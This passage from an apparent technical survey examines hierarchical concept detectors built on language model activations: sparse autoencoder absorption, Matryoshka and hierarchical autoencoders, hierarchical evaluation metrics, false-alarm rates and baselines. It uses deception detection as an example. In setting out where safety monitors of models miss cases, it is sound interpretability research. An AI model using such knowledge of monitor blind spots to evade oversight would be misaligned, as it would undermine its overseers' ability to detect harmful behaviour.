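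This kind of search would save a developer from training thousands of detectors her application doesn't need. It would work better for topics than for safety concepts. In ordinary text, deception may be too rare for its scores to vary much, so the search could drop the branch the developer most wants to keep. She would have to run the search on text with many examples of deception, or add those concepts by hand.

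## Finding the hierarchy in the activations instead of a taxonomy

WordNet, SUMO and a developer's own list of behaviors contain only concepts that someone thought to write down. A sparse autoencoder learns features without such a list, and researchers can look for general and specific concepts among them. They find hierarchies this way, but mostly shallow ones, and training the autoencoder tends to damage the general features that a hierarchy needs most.

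### Features that split

Given an activation x, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature in its dictionary and rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c

The first line is a linear probe with negative sums set to zero instead of a sigmoid, so every feature is a linear detector, though one without a name. The vector dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

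‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where the second term keeps most strengths at zero. Other versions cap the number of features that can be active at once.

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for periods, question marks and commas. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a real case in Gemma Scope, Google's public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. One autoencoder had separate features for words starting with lowercase *l* and words starting with uppercase *L*.

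To count such splits, they trained a probe on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Each addition that raised the F-measure by more than 0.03 counted as a further split. Splitting does little harm if the developer can find all the resulting features, because she can treat the general concept as present when any of them fires. But the hierarchy no longer has a single feature for the general concept at its top.

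### "Starts with S" and the word *short*

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on cases where a more specific feature fires instead. This is harder to notice than feature splitting because the general feature still looks intact.

Suppose s is the direction for "starts with S", t is the direction for whatever else is specific to the word *short*, and the two have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for *sand* is s, if we ignore what is specific to that word, and the activation for *short* is s + t. One dictionary has a separate feature for each direction, with d₁ = s and d₂ = t. Another has d₁ = s and d₂ = (s + t)/√2, and its "starts with S" feature uses the weights w₁ = s − t. On *short*, that feature's strength is (s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0.

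| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of "starts with S" on *sand* | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of "starts with S" on *short* | 1 | 0 |
| Strength of "short" on *short* | 1 | 1.41 |
| Active features on *short* | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength on *short* | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the two words perfectly, but absorption reduces the penalty on *short* from 2λ to 1.41λ. If the autoencoder caps the number of active features instead of penalizing them, absorption leaves room for another feature. Absorption is possible because *short* always starts with S, so the autoencoder never has to add t without s. The same is true of a taxonomy, where every instance of a concept is also an instance of its parent.

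Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The specific feature absorbed the general one, as in the table, so the detector for the general feature fired on only 20% of inputs and missed a fifth of its cases.

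The example of *short* comes from an autoencoder at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S (F-measure 0.81), but not on *short*. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. The vector of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

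Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this contribution by prompting it to name the first letter of *short* and switching off one feature at a time. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared after they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature's vector.

Absorption is especially bad for a general-level detector. A *mammal* feature might fire on pangolins and tapirs but not on dogs, because dogs are common enough to have their own feature. It would still fire only on passages about mammals. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, so they would have to test this one on dogs to discover the gap. In a cascade where the *dog* detector runs only after the *mammal* detector fires, the gap would also stop the *dog* detector from running.

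The activation still contains the information. In the example, d₁ still equals s, and s·(s + t) = 1, so a linear probe with d₁ as its weights would give *short* the full score. The vector d₂ is not wrong either, since it combines a general direction with a specific one, much as the *mammal* vector of Park and colleagues contains the *animal* vector. A developer could therefore turn a damaged general feature into a probe, but real features overlap, so she would have to test it like any other probe.

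Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. To measure it, they took the tokens that a supervised probe classifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which none of the letter's own features activates and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. It probably underestimates the problem, because it excludes cases where the general feature only weakens or where several specific features absorb it together.

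### Matryoshka autoencoders

The Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counters absorption by changing the reconstruction task. It has one dictionary in a fixed order, and the first few features have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features, the main part of the loss is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂(m)‖².

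In the largest experiment, the sum ran over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. All five reconstructions use the same strengths, so a feature that is active in a smaller dictionary is also active in the larger ones.

Suppose the dictionary has only the features "starts with S" and "short", in that order, and m is 1 or 2. With separate features, the errors on *short* are 1 and 0. With absorption they are 2 and 0, because the first feature is inactive and the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing. Absorption still uses one fewer active feature, but it now increases the error at m = 1. The loss does not discourage absorption in this way if the general feature and the specific one first appear in the same group, for example among the first 2,048 features.

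Bussmann and colleagues trained these autoencoders on layer 12 activations of Gemma 2 2B for 500 million tokens of text. The table compares one of them with an ordinary autoencoder when both average 40 active features per token.

| | Ordinary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
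| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The tenfold reduction in absorption seems worth the slightly worse reconstruction. Matryoshka features also kept their quality better in larger dictionaries, where those of other designs often got worse. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words such as *she*, *girl* and *Lily*. With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on *Lily*, which had its own feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features had both a feature for *Lily* and a complete one for female words.

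However, the absorption rates all come from spelling tests. First letters are convenient because anyone can check the labels, but the results don't show how often a *deception* feature fails on a specific kind of deception. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, uses the same test and counts a feature as representing a letter if its F-measure is above 0.4, a low standard for a detector. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that Matryoshka training does not fully remove the faults of sparse autoencoders.

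### Autoencoders with a built-in tree

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its features but does not identify any feature's parent. A hierarchical sparse autoencoder (H-SAE), which Muchane, Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the links between parent and child features into the network. It has a general autoencoder and, for each of that autoencoder's features, a small autoencoder that runs only when the feature fires.

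In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained an H-SAE with 361 general features and 16 children for each, a total of 6,137 features. For each input, the H-SAE keeps the 32 strongest general features and then one child of each. A child can't fire without its parent, which rules out absorption in its original form.

They compared this design with five others on image data. Since the other autoencoders have no explicit tree, the researchers built one from activations on 500,000 images. They linked a specific feature to a more general one if

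(the specific feature's total strength on images where the general one also fires) / (its total strength on all images)

was at least 0.9. Suppose a feature fires on three images with strengths 4, 3 and 1, and another feature fires on the first two. The ratio is 7/8, or 0.875, so they get no link. This method cannot find pairs in which absorption is common, because the general feature is then silent on the specific feature's images. Absorption therefore removes links from the graph, and the links that remain look better than the dictionary as a whole.

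The H-SAE's built-in tree had little meaning. The researchers measured a feature's specificity by how similar the images that activated it were to one another. In a sensible hierarchy, most children should be more specific than their parents, but in the H-SAE almost none were. This may be because a child has to fire whenever its parent does, even on an image that shows the general concept in no particular form.

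An ordinary autoencoder did better on this measure, and about a third of its features were included in a graph. A different kind of Matryoshka autoencoder had the best overall results. It is trained to reconstruct each image with several different numbers of active features, from 64 up to all 6,144. More than half of its features were included in its graph, which was the only one to extend well beyond two levels. The version with nested dictionaries, like that of Bussmann and colleagues, learned mostly abstract features with no clear order from general to specific. This makes it doubtful that the earlier features in such a dictionary are always more general.

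Grandien and colleagues also found a milder, "soft" absorption, in which both features fire but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. This persisted in the Matryoshka autoencoders and the H-SAE. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to miss the general concept where the specific one is clearest. Grandien and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept less sparse autoencoders to get consistent hierarchies.

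The links don't always mean "is a kind of", either. One graph placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings, and eggs under chickens. Another placed swimming pools and billiard tables under a shared *pool* feature. The image encoder had learned from captions, which use the word "pool" for both.

These experiments used only images. One set of activations came from Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that processes both text and images, but the researchers gave it no text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the H-SAE would work on text, such as sentences about dogs or deception, though absorption affects autoencoders for both kinds of data.

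### Organising features after training

Researchers can also take an existing dictionary and arrange its features. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) did this for a biology textbook, using Gemma Scope autoencoders at layers 20 and 21. They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and general prose, which they found by comparing each feature's activity in the biology book with its activity in textbooks on world history and geology. An automated judge then checked whether the concept in each feature's description was visible in the text, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

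They built a graph of the remaining features, linking those that fire in the same sentences. The weight of a link is the number of sentences in which both features fire, divided by the number in which at least one does. This measure does not show which feature is more general. If *animal* fires in 100 sentences and *dog* in ten of those, the weight is only 10/100, or 0.1, even though *animal* fires every time *dog* does. Two features for the same topic would get a much higher weight.

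The researchers built the hierarchy in a separate step, using text descriptions of the features. They converted each description into a vector, linked descriptions that were among each other's nearest neighbours, and repeatedly divided them into smaller groups. They then generated a name for each group from representative members and nearby features outside it. A second graph shows how features at layer 20 contribute to features at layer 21 on a chosen sentence. The hierarchy makes this graph easier to read by collapsing groups into single nodes, except where an active link runs within a group.

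The sentence-level graph matched the book's organisation fairly well: 87% of the total link weight connected features with the same main chapter. But Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they used the chapter divisions in the filtering. The filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, so it produced part of this match. The study also covered only one book, and its chapters group concepts by topic, so matching them doesn't test whether the tree contains correct is-a links.

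*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, an interactive map for browsing features. They applied it to 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini wrote a short explanation of each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, and another model turned the explanations into vectors. The program then takes random walks between similar explanations and promotes the features it visits most often to the next level of the map. A user can select one of these promoted features to display the features around it.

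A landmark represents its neighbours but is not necessarily more general than they are. The program might promote *terrier* to represent a group of dog breeds, which helps with browsing, but *terrier* would be a poor parent detector for the group. Errors in the explanations can also affect the map. The prompt marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and some explanations wrongly include the brackets as part of the concept. One describes interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler show examples of coherent groups but do not measure whether the map helps people find concepts.

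Both projects arrange features by the similarity of their English descriptions. The resulting hierarchy therefore partly comes from the model that processed the descriptions, so it isn't evidence that the original model's activations follow the same tree.

### Comparing learned features with ImageNet's hierarchy

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allows a more direct comparison because its 1,000 classes come from WordNet. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a separate autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a model that learned from unlabelled images. For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it and found the most specific WordNet concept that included them all. They then calculated

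coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all ImageNet classes under that concept).

At layer 24, one feature responded to seven of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. By layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. The autoencoder had no access to the taxonomy, so this is good evidence that some learned features match the taxonomy's general concepts.

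It is still only about 0.7% of the dictionary's 12,288 features. Some groups are very small. ImageNet's only whales are the grey whale and the orca, so a feature reaches full coverage by responding to just two classes. The measure can also be too harsh. If a feature responded to all 59 birds and to airliners, their shared concept would be so broad that coverage might fall to about 60/1,000, or 6%.

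Olson and colleagues found little feature activity in early layers, and the number of features with high coverage grew in later layers. These results contradict the claim in their discussion that early layers align more strongly with the hierarchy. The study also tests features one at a time, so a *whale* feature with full coverage does not show that the dictionary has an *animal* feature that fires on whales.

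### Splitting a concept that already has a name

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (ICLR 2026) introduced concept splitting for concept embedding models. These models compute a vector for each of several named concepts and predict answers from those vectors. If one of the concepts is *fruit*, concept splitting looks for groups among the *fruit* vectors that might correspond to apples and bananas, without labels for either. A Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model then predicts answers using concepts at both levels. A successor extends the approach to hierarchies with more levels.

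Concept embedding models are built to predict through concepts, so their designers can make the answers depend on the discovered concepts. Developers usually apply a detector to a model that someone else has finished training. If a developer finds an apparent *apple* group in a language model's activations, she has no guarantee that the model's answers depend on it. She could still use the method by collecting activations on which a tested *deception* probe fires and looking for groups among them. The parent detector would then have a name and a known error rate, but the search could not find any kind of deception that the probe misses.

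### Given and learned hierarchies compared

| | Probes for a given taxonomy | Features from an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | concepts that someone has listed | patterns that help reconstruct the training activations |
| Names | chosen before training | added afterwards |
| Control | the developer can add or replace one concept | the developer can't order a particular concept |
| Hierarchy | supplied by people | inferred, or built in without fixed meanings |
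| Main cost | labelled examples for every concept | one large training run, then interpretation |

The main advantage of learned features is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to list, but their coverage is incomplete. A rare concept contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so training may not produce a feature for it even if it is important for safety. Enlarging the dictionary is an inefficient remedy. Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that, after a dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts.

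Names are less reliable when the hierarchy is learned from activations, because they are based on a sample of the passages that activate each feature. An absorbed "starts with S" feature would get the right name from such a sample but still fail to activate on *short*. With a given taxonomy, each concept is named before its detector is trained, so the developer can test the detector against a definition, although a badly chosen dataset can still train a probe to detect something else.

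The effort required depends on how many concepts the developer needs. At HatCat's rate of 100 training passages per concept, a family of 7,947 detectors requires about 795,000 labelled passages. An autoencoder needs no labels and learns all its features in one run, but someone then has to interpret them. Concept Explorer needed 36,864 generated explanations for one layer of a small model. Running the detectors takes about the same amount of compute with either method if each feature has a fixed threshold, because a feature is then a linear probe. A developer who has found 100 useful features can run only those.

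For detecting a few known behaviors, a given taxonomy with supervised probes is the better choice, especially since probes usually beat single autoencoder features. Learned features are more useful for finding concepts the taxonomy lacks. Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the upper levels of the hierarchy and discovering the lower ones, so the developer would still control the general concepts. She could train a probe for *deception*, look for features that fire on different parts of its positive examples, and write definitions for the promising ones. Each new concept would need its own labelled examples and tests before she added it to the hierarchy.

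## Evaluating a whole family of detectors

Suppose a developer trains a detector for each of the 7,269 concepts in HatCat's *sumo-wordnet-v4*, and the five most general detectors do no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5, while all the others reach 0.95. The average AUROC is still 0.9497, because those five make up less than 0.1% of the family. In a cascade, however, they would make the whole family unreliable.

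An average over single detectors also doesn't show how they behave together. A developer usually tests each one on its own passages, so she doesn't learn how often the *dog* detector fires on cats, how often it fires when the *mammal* detector doesn't, or how many of the 7,269 fire wrongly on the same token. Measuring these requires running the whole family on one shared set of passages. Nobody can check each passage for thousands of concepts, but a labeller can mark the most specific concepts in it, and the developer can use the taxonomy to add the more general ones. She should also have people check a sample of the apparent false alarms, because some will be concepts the labeller missed.

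### Partial credit for near misses

If a passage is about a terrier and the family reports a cat, ordinary accuracy treats the mistake as no better than reporting a car. Hierarchical precision and recall give credit for the ancestors that the two concepts share. Let T be the set of true concepts with all their ancestors, and P the set of reported concepts with all theirs. Then

hierarchical precision = |P ∩ T| / |P|

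hierarchical recall = |P ∩ T| / |T|,

and hierarchical F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here T is {*terrier*, *dog*, *mammal*, *animal*} and P is {*cat*, *mammal*, *animal*}. They share two concepts, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. A report of *car* would score 0.

These measures are common, but *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) notes that researchers still don't agree on which ones to use. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) describes several faults, including that the score depends on how many general concepts the taxonomy has. WordNet puts six more concepts above *animal*, from *organism* up to *entity*. If the developer includes them, P and T share eight concepts instead of two, and F1 for the same mistake rises from 0.57 to 0.84.

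The measures can also give a near mistake and a distant one the same score. Suppose a passage is about a dog, and the family correctly reports *dog* but also reports either *cat* or *fish*, where *fish* is directly under *animal*. Either mistake adds one wrong concept to P, so F1 is 0.86 in both cases. Concepts with several parents also distort the score. If *wolf* and *dog* are both under *canine*, which is under *animal*, reporting a dog instead of a wolf scores 0.67. Giving *dog* a second parent, *domestic animal*, lowers this to 0.57, although the mistake is the same.

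To fix these problems, Kosmopoulos and colleagues ignore everything above the lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific concept that the true and reported concepts share. For *terrier* and *cat*, the LCA is *mammal*, so T becomes {*terrier*, *dog*, *mammal*} and P becomes {*cat*, *mammal*}. The table compares the two versions of F1 when the passage is about a terrier.

| Most specific concept reported | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, LCA version |
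|---|---|---|---|---|
| *terrier* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *dog* | 1 | 3/4 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| *cat* | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| *animal* | 1 | 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The LCA score for *cat* stays at 0.40 however many concepts the taxonomy has above *mammal*. Adding *fish* to a correct report of *dog* now lowers the score more than adding *cat* does (to 0.67 rather than 0.80), and the second parent of *dog* does not affect the score. But the LCA version gives *cat* and *animal* the same score, although *cat* is false and *animal* is only vague. The developer should therefore report precision and recall separately.

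Kosmopoulos and colleagues also propose Multi-label Graph Induced Accuracy (MGIA), which pairs each true or reported concept with the nearest one in the other set and counts the links between them. *Terrier* and *cat* are three links apart. If the maximum penalty is five links for each of the two concepts, the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Kosmopoulos and colleagues generally prefer the LCA version because MGIA can count the same part of the tree more than once.

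The choice of measure can change which system looks best. Kosmopoulos and colleagues rescored 17 systems from a 2012 competition to sort texts into 36,504 categories. One system came last by ordinary accuracy, sixth by hierarchical F1 and ninth by the LCA version. It reported every category on the path from the root down, about 10.6 per text, when the correct number averaged 1.9. A perfect family with one detector per concept would also report the whole path, because a terrier should set off *dog*, *mammal* and *animal* too. Scoring the family by ordinary accuracy on the most specific labels would count those correct detections as errors.

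Hierarchical scores also hide contradictions. If *dog* fires and *mammal* doesn't, the calculation adds *mammal* to P anyway, so the family gets the same score as one whose detectors agree. The developer has to measure contradictions separately.

### Levels, siblings and links

Results by level are the easiest to collect. For each level, the developer can report the median detector and the worst tenth, at the false alarm rate she intends to use. Errors can occur at general levels too. Sakata and colleagues' method placed the dolphin correctly in Cetacea and then wrongly among the fish. The choice of negatives also affects the comparison between levels. The siblings of *terrier* are other breeds of dog, which resemble terriers far more than vehicles resemble animals. A test on siblings therefore gets harder further down the tree, and scores can fall with depth even if the detectors are equally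 good. Testing each level on random text as well helps to distinguish harder tests from worse detectors.

Random text reveals little about confusion among siblings. If the *dog* detector fires on 30% of passages about cats, and one passage in 1,000 is about a cat, this confusion adds only 0.03 percentage points to the false alarm rate. To measure it, the developer takes passages that are about exactly one of the siblings and runs all the siblings' detectors on them. The results might look like this:

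| Passages about | *dog* fires | *cat* fires | *horse* fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 95% | 12% | 2% |
| cats | 30% | 93% | 1% |
| horses | 6% | 3% | 96% |

The average of the six wrong entries is 9%, which could serve as the confusion score for this group. The full table is more useful because it shows that most of the confusion comes from the *dog* detector firing on cats. That detector probably needs more cats among its negative examples.

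Existing benchmarks don't necessarily include this test. *AxBench* (Wu et al.) tested detectors on sets of 500 concepts with no hierarchy. Its hard negatives use words related to the concept in a different sense, for example a text about a savings bank for a riverbank detector. This catches detectors that respond to a word, but a *dog* detector that fires on cats could still pass.

For the links between levels, the developer can measure how often a child fires without its parent:

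violation rate = (tokens where the child fires and the parent does not) / (tokens where the child fires).

If *dog* fires on 1,000 tokens and *mammal* does not fire on 150 of them, the violation rate is 15%. Labels show which detector is wrong. If 120 of the 150 tokens are about dogs, most of the violations are misses by *mammal*.

The developer has to calculate this rate from the raw decisions of all the detectors, because a cascade runs a child only when its parent fires and so always has a violation rate of zero. A *mammal* detector that fires on everything also produces a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the parents' false alarm rates.

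Detectors can contradict each other even in a family with two levels. *HiRoute* (2026) trains a small network on a frozen language model's last-layer activations. One output classifies a text as safe or risky, and another independently predicts the category of risk. Each output learns from its own dataset so that the few risk categories don't distort the general boundary between safe and risky texts. That seems sensible, but the design doesn't prevent the first output from classifying a text as safe while the second gives it a high score for fraud.

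Measuring a cascade's misses also requires running the detectors without it. The developer can run every detector on labelled passages, save the scores, and then apply the cascade's rules to them. Suppose the *dog* detector detects 950 of 1,000 passages about dogs on its own, but only 870 within the cascade. Its ancestors blocked the other 80, or 8.4% of the 950. The saved scores also show which ancestor blocked each passage, so the developer knows which threshold to lower.

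Calibration should be measured separately at each level because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a family produces 1,000 scores near 0.8, half from general detectors and half from specific ones. If the concept is present in 95% of the first half and 65% of the second, the overall rate is 80%, which matches the scores even though neither group is well calibrated.

Specific concepts are also rarer, so the developer has to correct for how common each concept is before comparing scores across levels. If the detectors were calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.95 means a probability of about 50% for *animal* when one passage in 20 involves an animal, but about 0.2% for *terrier* when one in 10,000 involves a terrier.

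### Eighty false alarms per token

Even if a family can monitor thousands of concepts in real time, as HatCat claims, false alarms may make it unusable. If each of 8,000 detectors fires wrongly on 1% of tokens, the family raises

8,000 × 0.01 = 80

false alarms per token, or 40,000 in an answer of 500 tokens. The average is the same whether or not the detectors err independently. If their errors are correlated, a few tokens might set off hundreds of detectors while others set off none.

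The developer can raise the thresholds, but she will miss more true cases. Suppose each detector's scores follow a normal distribution for both positive and negative tokens, with the same spread, and the detector catches 95% of positives at a 1% false alarm rate. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.997. Raising the threshold has this effect:

| False alarm rate per detector | False alarms per 1,000 tokens, whole family | Positive tokens caught |
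|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 81% |
| 0.01% | 800 | 60% |
| 0.0001% | 8 | 22% |

These excellent detectors have to miss more than three quarters of the positive tokens to get down to eight false alarms per 1,000 tokens. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make the trade-off worse. The developer would also need to test a single detector on about three million negative tokens without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it had reached the false-alarm rate in the last row.

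She could instead require a detector to fire on three tokens in a row. If false alarms were independent from one token to the next, three in a row would occur with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, giving the same eight false alarms per 1,000 tokens. If misses were independent too, the detector would still catch a concept present on ten consecutive tokens more than 99.9% of the time, but it would catch one present on only three tokens 86% of the time (0.95³) and would always miss one present on fewer. *Terrier* might be only two tokens long, although later tokens may also carry the concept. The alarm would also come at least two tokens late, which matters if the developer wants to stop the model before it finishes a sentence.

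The independence assumption is unrealistic because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If a false alarm on one token has an 80% chance of being followed by another on the next, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064, and the family still produces about 51 false alarms per token. The developer has to measure how long false alarms last before she can tell how much this rule will help.

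The rolling windows that Kramár and colleagues used are a less strict version of this rule, because one low score among high ones doesn't cancel the alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* introduced an earlier version that used plain averages. Both studies tested the method on a single concept.

A cascade reduces the number of false alarms by running fewer detectors. If about 286 run on each token, as in the earlier estimate for HatCat, a 1% false alarm rate gives about three false alarms per token. The true number is probably higher, because the cascade runs the detectors closest to the text's subject, which are the most likely to fire on a sibling concept by mistake.

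The count also depends on what the developer treats as one alarm. If a passage about a toy sets off the detectors for *terrier*, *dog*, *mammal* and *animal*, there are four detector errors but only one mistake for the user to investigate. Reporting both the number of detector errors and the number of separate incidents would make families easier to compare.

### Does the hierarchy help?

A family can do well on all these measurements without benefiting from its taxonomy. The most direct check is to compare it with a flat set, in which each detector runs independently. *Filter based Taxonomy Modification for Improving Hierarchical Classification* (2016) uses such a baseline for text, with a separate logistic regression for each of the most specific categories. The flat detectors should have the same training passages and number of parameters as the hierarchical family. If only the hierarchical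 family trains on sibling negatives, any improvement may come from the negatives rather than from the way it combines scores. Both sets should also run at the same false alarm rate, since a cascade can look more precise just because it fires less often.

A second comparison uses a shuffled taxonomy. The developer keeps the shape of the tree but moves concepts around within each level, so *dog* might end up under *vehicle* and *car* under *mammal*. If she keeps the old detectors, the real taxonomy will easily score higher, because a *vehicle* detector doesn't fire on most passages about dogs. For a fairer test, she can retrain each parent's detector on passages about its new children. The *vehicle* detector would then learn to fire on passages about dogs, and the comparison would show whether natural groups are easier to detect than arbitrary ones.

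*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how to make such a control stricter. It tests probes for WordNet categories on a small language model, Pythia-160M, at 32 points during the model's training. It shuffles labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length and other surface features, so a probe can't beat the control just by detecting those features. A developer could likewise swap only concepts that are about equally common and have the same number of examples.

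The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles for each category, so even when the real labels do better than every shuffle, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A p-value of 0.01 would take at least 99 shuffles. Retraining thousands of parent detectors that many times takes a lot of compute, but the developer could run the test on one branch of the taxonomy.

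She can also test parts of the tree. *Inconsistent Node Flattening for Improving Top-down Hierarchical Classification* (2017) compares an expert hierarchy for classification with versions that lack the top level, the bottom level or several levels. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026) compares human taxonomies with versions revised by a language model. For concept detectors, removing the top level would be a good first experiment, because many passages involve several top-level concepts and the top-level detectors can block everything below them.

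The last baseline is a language model prompted to say whether a concept is present in the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that this costs too much to be practical for monitoring many concepts, and that a model reading only the text would miss what the monitored model represents internally when it produces misleading text. Both are good reasons to want probes, but the developer should still make the comparison on a sample of concepts. If the prompted model does better, the activations may not be adding much for those concepts. The developer should also put some effort into the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to theirs, though none was significantly better.

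### What published comparisons have found

A literature search found no study that compares a hierarchical family of detectors with a flat set or a shuffled taxonomy for detecting concepts in a language model's activations. Sakata and colleagues come close by fitting a separate map for each level, but their baselines are a support vector machine and simple averaging, which don't show what the hierarchy itself contributes.

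Some papers compare probes with prompted models on flat sets of concepts or single concepts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives AxBench's results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where the mean AUROC was about 0.946 for linear probes and 0.921 for prompting. The probes had an advantage, because each learned from labelled examples of its concept while the prompt contained only the concept's description. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes beat GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini on WildGuard, a safety test set, but it describes the experiment as preliminary, and newer models might do better. Kramár and colleagues say their best probes for cyberattacks perform comparably to prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Probes therefore seem competitive with prompted models while using much less compute, but these results don't show that a hierarchy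 improves them.

The closest evidence about hierarchy comes from image classification. In *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues trained the same network either as a flat classifier or as a tree. The tree version predicts the probability of each child given its parent, then multiplies these probabilities along the path from the root to a class. They measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the taxonomy the nearest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes is.

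| Images | Classifier | Wrong answers | Average severity per mistake | Average severity per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, 608 classes | flat | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet subset, 608 classes | tree | 34.2% | 6.94 | 2.38 |
| Species, 1,010 classes | flat | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Species, 1,010 classes | tree | 45.0% | 2.36 | 1.06 |

The tree made more mistakes on both datasets, and its mistakes were only slightly milder. On the ImageNet subset, its average severity per image was clearly worse. The average severity per mistake can improve when a classifier adds many mild mistakes, so a developer should look at both averages.

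Other ways of using the hierarchy worked better. Bertinetto and colleagues changed the training penalty so that errors about general categories counted more. On the species data, a mild version lowered the severity per mistake from 2.43 to 2.33 without increasing the number of mistakes. A stronger version lowered it to 2.16 but raised the share of wrong answers to 52%.

They also repeated the experiments on randomised hierarchies. Mistakes became much more severe, as measured on the random tree, but in several settings the network made fewer of them than with the real tree. The first result suggests that a network can't easily learn to make mild mistakes when the taxonomy groups things that don't look alike. The second suggests that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether a taxonomy is meaningful.

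These networks were trained on labeled images to assign one class to each image, whereas a detector family uses an existing model's activations and can detect many concepts at once. The results are therefore weak evidence about detector families, but they show that a hierarchy can reduce accuracy, so developers of detector families should compare theirs with a flat baseline.

### Judging a published family

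| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do the general detectors work? | results for each level, including the worst detectors | one average for the whole family |
| Can it tell siblings apart? | false alarm rates on passages about siblings | negatives drawn only from random text |
| Do parents and children agree? | violation rates from raw decisions | rates measured after a cascade or a correction |
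| What does the cascade miss? | true cases blocked, by concept | only speed and memory use |
| How many false alarms will a user see? | a count for the whole family on ordinary text | accuracy on balanced test sets |
| Can one trust the scores? | calibration by level, at realistic frequencies | one calibration curve for all levels |
| Does the taxonomy help? | a flat set and shuffled taxonomies, trained on the same data | no baseline, or one with less data |
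| Do the activations add anything? | a prompted model reading the same text | comparison only with chance |
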